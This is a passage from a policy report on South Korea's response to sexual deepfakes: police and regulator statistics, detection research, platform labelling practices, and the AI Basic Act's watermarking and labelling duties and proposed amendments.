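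That objection applies to watermarks too. They can help identify a fake, but they do nothing about a boy's wish to humiliate a classmate. In July 2026, nearly two years after the scandal, police referred eight middle-school boys to prosecutors or a juvenile court over fakes made from everyday photos of girls at their school. 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) reported ten victims.

### What the figures count

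The table below compares the content regulator's figures with those of the police and the national victims' centre. The regulator's figures come from The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). The centre's figure for 2023 comes from SCMP's *South Korea digital sex crimes soar amid rise AI deepfake technology* (2025), and its figures for 2024 and 2025 come from 김 and 안.

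| Year | Items before the regulator | Cases reported to police | Cases at the victims' centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 | 156 | – |
| 2022 | 3,574 | 160 | – |
| 2023 | 7,187 | 180 | 423 |
| 2024 | 23,109 | 964 (to 25 October) | 1,384 |
| 2025 | 15,808 | 1,603 (January to October) | 1,616 |
| 2026 | 17,378 (January to August) | 1,176 (January to October) | – |

The regulator counts pieces of content for review, not victims. One victim may account for many items if people keep reposting the same fake, and a more thorough search can raise the total even if no new crimes occur. 백 and 박 give the same figures for 2021 to 2023, and 23,107 for 2024, but call them requests for correction, which the regulator makes when it wants material removed or blocked.

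At the pace of its first eight months, 2026 would end with about 26,000 items, more than in 2024. But police cases fell by about a quarter, which police attribute to heavier penalties and the government's wider response. They may be right, but reports also rise and fall with publicity, and the new offences changed what people could report. The police figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 김 also gives 1,168 deepfake cases for the period from mid-November 2025 to October 2026, slightly fewer than for January to October alone.

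Both trends could be real, because old fakes can keep circulating after the number of new offenders falls. The victims' centre's figures offer some support for this, since 871 of its 1,616 cases in 2025 involved people it had already been helping before that year.

### Police detection work

By late 2026 the police were funding analysis that does not rely on watermarks. On 15 October the National Office of Investigation announced that it was developing a detector that examines pictures, sound and text together. It would check, for instance, whether a speaker's lips match the voice and the voice matches the subtitles. 박 puts the budget of the 2025–2027 police research programme at 9.1 billion won (over $6 million).

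In 2026 the interior ministry agreed to let the gender equality ministry and the media regulator use its AI deepfake analysis model to respond to sexual crimes, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Use 'AI Deepfake Analysis Model' to Respond to Sexual Crimes* (2026). This is probably the model the ministry used for the local elections.

박 cites a June 2026 Irish review of 50 detection methods, which found that detectors' performance dropped by 10 to 20% on data unlike their training data. Attackers who knew how an undefended detector worked could fool it more than 80% of the time.

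Forensic work on suspects' devices may matter more for sexual deepfakes, because the victim usually knows that the picture is false. Provincial police forces now have 52 specialist AI analysts. Police are also developing ways to recover the instructions a suspect gave an AI service and to identify the program that made a fake. A separate project, with 10 billion won for 2026 to 2029, deals with AI models that people run on their own computers, and could help with fakes made using downloaded models. Investigators still need to obtain a suspect's device first, and they depend on account records, links and the original files to find the suspect.

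## How Korean platforms label AI content and what the law requires

Companies like Kakao both make AI generators and run platforms where users post AI content. Kakao can mark everything its own generator produces because it controls the software. As a platform, it can also label or remove what users post, but this is harder because fakes can come from any tool and the platform often cannot tell that they are fake. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates the makers of AI services and places no labelling duty on platforms that only host what users post.

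### Preparations for the April 2024 election

KISO's March 2024 statement, which confirmed the Karlo watermark, also covered Kakao's competitors. Naver, the country's largest portal, concentrated on what users post. According to KISO, it had opened a section for election falsehoods and deepfakes on the front page of its reporting centre. It also warned users against misusing deepfake technology when they uploaded a video to a Naver blog or forum, or searched for deepfake-related terms.

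SK Communications, which runs the smaller portal Nate, instead planned to limit requests to its image generator that named major politicians. Such a block applies before a picture exists, so there is no label to crop off. But it protects only the people on the list, and a company could not have listed the schoolgirls and teachers whom offenders targeted later that year.

By then the three portals and KISO had also added harmful deepfake-related search terms to a shared database for protecting young users. This was probably the measure in the statement most relevant to sexual deepfakes, and it came at least five months before the scandal.

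### What changed after August

There is little record of what Naver and Kakao did on their own services when the scandal broke. Neither is known to have changed its terms, reporting forms, removal rules or search warnings in those weeks. They may have made changes without announcing them, or seen no need to, since both already banned such sexual material and the fakes circulated mainly on Telegram, which neither controls.

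Kakao's changes to its own AI development are clearer. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2024 Group Technology Ethics Report'... Enhancing Safety and Transparency* describes a safety checklist, new that year, that teams must go through whenever they launch or update an AI service. Kakao also adopted a policy on how its employees use generative AI. The committee behind these rules had been reorganized in April, so the rules were not necessarily a response to the scandal. They also govern what Kakao builds, so they would not have helped a student whose classmate had posted a fake of her.

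### How companies mark their own AI's output

Samsung was marking images before Kakao announced the Karlo watermark. Its support page *When saving an AI-edited photo, can others recognize it as AI-edited*, dated 15 January 2024, said that images edited with AI would include a watermark. Two years later, on the day the AI Basic Act took effect, The Asia Business Daily's *We Complied"... Mandatory Watermarking Under the 'AI Framework Act'* reported that Samsung and the mobile operator SK Telecom put visible marks on AI-generated images.

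Kakao did the same for videos made with Kanana Template in KakaoTalk. The logo "kanana" appears in the lower right corner of each video. Kakao also told the newspaper that it had added the new labelling duty to its terms of service. People who know that Kanana is Kakao's AI will understand the logo, but others could take it for the name of a video app.

Naver and the Korean software company ESTsoft had joined C2PA, the group behind the standard for signed provenance records. There is little public information about how Naver marks pictures from its own generators, and its membership does not show that it attaches such records to them.

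Some smaller companies also adopted watermarks early. AnchorNode, which makes an AI tool for producing games, began putting a visible "gameAify" mark on its images in late 2025, despite the cost. DeepBrain AI released an invisible watermark in January 2026 and used it on its own video platform.

For companies without such resources, the security firm MarkAny offers a free package that combines C2PA records with visible and invisible watermarks. In *마크애니, AI 기본법 대응 돕는다…‘C2PA 패키지’ 지속 지원*, 방 (2026) reports that MarkAny's chief executive argues South Korea should adopt C2PA because writing its own standard could leave the country isolated. MarkAny has a commercial interest because it sells this kind of technology, but the argument is sound, since Korean users receive pictures from foreign generators and a purely Korean standard would be no use for reading their records.

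The table below covers the marks companies put on their own AI's output. A dash means the point is unconfirmed, so the company may still have the feature.

| Company and product | Visible label | Invisible watermark | Signed record | Public detector | In place by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, AI-edited photos | Yes | – | – | – | January 2024 |
| Kakao, Karlo AI Profile | – | Yes | – | None known | March 2024 |
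| SK Telecom, AI images | Yes | – | – | – | January 2026 |
| Naver, AI images | – | – | C2PA member | – | January 2026 |
| DeepBrain AI, AI Studio | – | Yes | – | – | January 2026 |
| Kakao, Kanana Template | "kanana" logo | SynthID, added September 2026 | – | Google's site, since October 2026 | January 2026 |

Kanana Template is the only product in the table known to combine a visible label with a watermark that anyone can check.

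### Who must label, and how

The AI Basic Act places its duties on "AI business operators". Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, explains that the term covers developers that supply an AI system, such as Naver with its HyperCLOVA model, and companies that build a product on someone else's system. It also covers foreign companies whose services affect users in Korea.

Under Article 31, these companies must both tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI and label its output as AI-generated. A separate, stricter rule applies to sound, images and video that are hard to distinguish from reality. Lawyers and officials call this material "deepfakes", even when it doesn't show a real person. The stricter rule would therefore cover a photorealistic picture of an invented street, but not an obvious cartoon of the president.

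The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* explains that the science ministry wrote more detailed guidelines because companies had found the law and its enforcement decree alone too hard to apply. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, a revised version came out on 27 January 2026, five days after the Act took effect.

While an AI-generated picture stays inside an app, a notice or logo on the screen is enough. Once a user can download or share it, the company has to mark the picture itself. For ordinary output, the mark can be one that people can perceive or one that only a machine can read, such as an invisible watermark or metadata. If the company chooses a machine-readable mark, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output.

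Suppose a woman generates a cartoon of a cat and saves it to her phone. The company can hide a watermark in the file and, as she downloads it, show her a message that it was made with AI, which she already knows. If she sends the cartoon to a friend, the friend sees no label and would need a detector to find the watermark. Shin & Kim's summary of the guidance doesn't mention a duty to offer the public a detector.

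This hardly matters for a cartoon cat, but for realistic output the ministry accepts only marks that people can perceive. A realistic video must show throughout that it is AI-generated, for example with a logo in the corner, while an audio recording needs only a short statement at the beginning. Shin & Kim point to an exception in Article 31 for artistic or creative works, although the newspaper says the deepfake rule has none. In such works, the company may show the notice at another time or convey it in a way that is not visible, so as not to spoil the work.

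The ban on relying on invisible marks seems to come from the guidelines more than from the law. The enforcement decree lets companies present the label "visually, audibly, or via software", as long as users can readily perceive it. A company could try to argue that a detector built into an app meets that requirement.

The invisible watermark on Karlo AI Profile would not have met the ministry's standard, because a realistic portrait of a customer reading the news would also have needed a visible label. Karlo never had to meet that standard, since Kakao had closed the Karlo API and moved on to Kanana well before the Act took effect.

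### The fine and the grace period

A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 30 million won ($20,400), according to Malay Mail (2026). That is a small sum for Kakao or Google, but it could hurt a start-up.

The government is not yet collecting fines. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft enforcement decree in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least a year for fines. Officials are also holding off on investigations, except in unusual cases involving deaths, human rights violations or harm to the nation. The grace period cannot end before 22 January 2027, so companies labelling content in December 2026 still faced no real threat of a fine.

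Many companies were also unsure what to do. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries about the Act by September 2026, and that 212 of them (46%) concerned the transparency duty. Enquiries are an imperfect measure of confusion, because this duty affects far more companies than the Act's rules on high-risk uses do.

A bill that Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party introduced in the National Assembly in July 2026 would exempt AI from the labelling requirement if it only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user supplied. 박 (2026), in *생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화"...김우영 의원, AI기본법 개정안 발의*, gives colour correction and background generation as examples of work that the present wording might cover. Colour correction is an easy case, but a new background can deceive viewers, for example by placing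 a real politician at a rally he never attended. The bill's effect would therefore depend heavily on how officials interpret "substantially".

On 26 July, Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party introduced a bill that would require developers of AI models to add a machine-readable mark, and companies that build services on those models to add a label that users can see. If this rule had existed in 2024, it would have settled the uncertainty about Karlo's API, because Kakao would have had to watermark every picture and developers using the API would have had to add a visible label.

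Members introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, including these two, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). In early August, seven were before the science and communications committee and two were still open for public comment. Neither Kim's bill nor Ahn's would extend the labelling duty to people who post AI content.

### Whether the scandal shaped the duty

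The science ministry had already proposed compulsory watermarks in May 2024, citing fake news. On 28 August, nine days after the university cases became public, Kim Nam-chul, a director general at the ministry, told a forum that the ministry was preparing to add "a watermark system related to fake news and deepfakes" to the AI Basic Act. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark* reported the plan as a countermeasure to the harms of deepfakes. Kim also admitted that the law could do little about Telegram, which had no servers in Korea.

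The Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), dates its enactment to 21 January 2025. A legal commentary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, presents the labelling duty as a response to concern about deepfake sex crimes.

The scandal probably had less influence on the labelling duty than that suggests. It gave the ministry a more urgent argument and may have helped the Act through the Assembly, but the ministry had already chosen labelling as its remedy. Labelling is also better suited to fake news, because nobody in the Telegram rooms was being deceived. If legislators had designed the duty around the scandal, it would probably address the people who made and shared the fakes, which it doesn't.

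The Act might apply to the Telegram bots that turned photos into nudes, since a bot that serves Korean users looks like an AI service. But a fine for a missing label is unlikely to deter anyone who already risks prison for running such a bot.

### Uploaders and platforms

People who use an AI tool to make their own content are "users" under the Act, and the duty does not apply to them. Shin & Kim's example is a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora. A film studio that buys AI effects is generally a user as well, and a streaming service that only shows the film has no duty either.

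This leaves a gap that is easy to exploit. Suppose a man makes a realistic video of a local politician with a generator that puts a logo in the corner. He crops out the logo and posts the video on a blog. The generator's maker has complied with the Act, and neither the man nor the blog's host had a duty to label the video. Shin & Kim note that the law provides no basis for penalising anyone other than an AI business operator for removing a mark during distribution. The man may still have broken election or defamation law, depending on what the video shows.

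One bill would narrow the gap by amending the Network Act, the main law on online services, to require advertisement publishers to label AI content. It would not cover ordinary posts, and there is no sign that it has passed. In October 2026 the government's broadcasting and media commission was still promising parliament a labelling system for AI-generated content, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 김종철 “알고리즘 투명성 확보”…이진숙 제척 논란에 국감 한때 중단*. In September, 박 reported that the commission also planned a separate law to protect users of online AI services and expected to begin consulting on it in late November or early December.

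At a seminar on 16 November, the lawyer Park Ji-yeon of the firm Bae, Kim & Lee argued that social networks and streaming services have no clear duty to keep a label that a generator has attached. Park wants a separate law to create that duty, because the company that adds a label and the company that must preserve it are different businesses. The change would be modest, since a platform could comply by keeping the metadata when it processes an upload and would not have to work out which unlabelled posts came from AI. The science ministry's own reform of the Act mainly concerns who the Act covers. A study group had met 49 times since March to prepare the reform, and the ministry planned a public hearing on it in December.

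A revision of the Network Act that took effect on 7 July 2026 requires large platforms to act against illegal and manipulated information. The government can order the removal of illegal information, while platforms handle manipulated information under their own policies (서, 2026, *입법조사처 "7·7 정통망법, 표현의 자유 위축 우려…별도 온라인 안전법 필요*). Sexual deepfakes count as illegal information, while an AI-made hoax may count only as manipulated information.

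KISO's committee made its first findings of manipulated information on 22 September. It reviewed 11 posts referred by member companies and asked for the removal of three. The first used a fake newspaper page, made with AI, to distort the history of the Gwangju uprising of May 1980. The second was an advertisement for clay beds that blamed tuberculosis on concrete floors, and in the third a business passed off another firm's work as its own. KISO considers whether the poster knew the material was false and meant to cause harm or gain unfairly, and whether the material damages other people's rights or the public interest. These criteria apply whether or not AI was used, so an AI label on the newspaper page would not necessarily have prevented the removal request.

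Enforcement of the revised law has been weak. Two months after it took effect, only one of the nine large platforms designated by the commission, the forum site DC Inside, had submitted its policies and data on manipulated information. Kim Jong-cheol, who chairs the commission, told parliament that the commission had no way to force the others to comply. The National Assembly Research Service worries that platforms facing overlapping penalties will instead delete too much. It proposes an online safety law under which platforms would assess risks in advance and users could contest removals.

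### What the platforms did in November 2026

In a comparison of platforms published on 18 November, 박 found that Kakao and Naver approached AI content quite differently. Kakao labels AI-made short videos in KakaoTalk's "Now" tab. If it finds one without a label, it asks the poster to correct it. Kakao also limits the tab to videos suitable for all ages and uses software and staff to watch for harmful ones.

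Kakao bases this practice on the AI Basic Act, but the Act does not require platforms to label videos that users made elsewhere, so Kakao is doing more than the law requires, at least in this part of KakaoTalk. It has not published how many unlabelled videos it finds or how it finds them.

Naver relies on its general rules. It removes posts that show explicit sex or gruesome violence or that could cause sexual humiliation, and it may restrict the accounts behind them. These rules apply to both deepfakes and camera footage. They don't cover harmless but misleading videos, such as the clip that spread that autumn of the chairmen of Samsung and SK Group dancing to a girl group's song. A label is the right remedy for a joke like that, since few people would want it deleted.

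Foreign platforms put more responsibility on the uploader. TikTok requires a label on AI content that shows people or scenes realistically, and YouTube also requires posters to disclose their use of AI. A Korean who posts the same clip on several services may therefore have to label it on one and not on another. Critics say the overall response is less effective because platforms differ in how they handle labelling, reporting and removal. They also argue that platforms remove deepfakes too slowly to keep up with their spread. 박 gives no removal times to show which company is slowest.

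None of the platforms compared has a separate report category for deepfakes. On KakaoTalk's short videos, a victim would choose "obscene or sexual acts" from a menu that also covers spam and abuse, then fill in a removal request. Some categories require supporting documents. Naver's form asks for the reporter's name, date of birth and user ID, and the post's address. Its categories include illegal filming, election falsehoods and impersonation. Naver has evidently removed the deepfake section it opened before the 2024 election or merged it into another category, but the section for election falsehoods remains.

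The platforms' reason is that sexual and violent deepfakes already fall under their bans on obscene and violent posts. This is correct under their rules, and it helps victims, who can report a picture without knowing or proving that AI made it. But a fake of a real classmate enters the same queue as ordinary pornography, which may be less urgent. Platforms could ask whether the picture shows the person reporting it or someone they know, and move those reports to the front.
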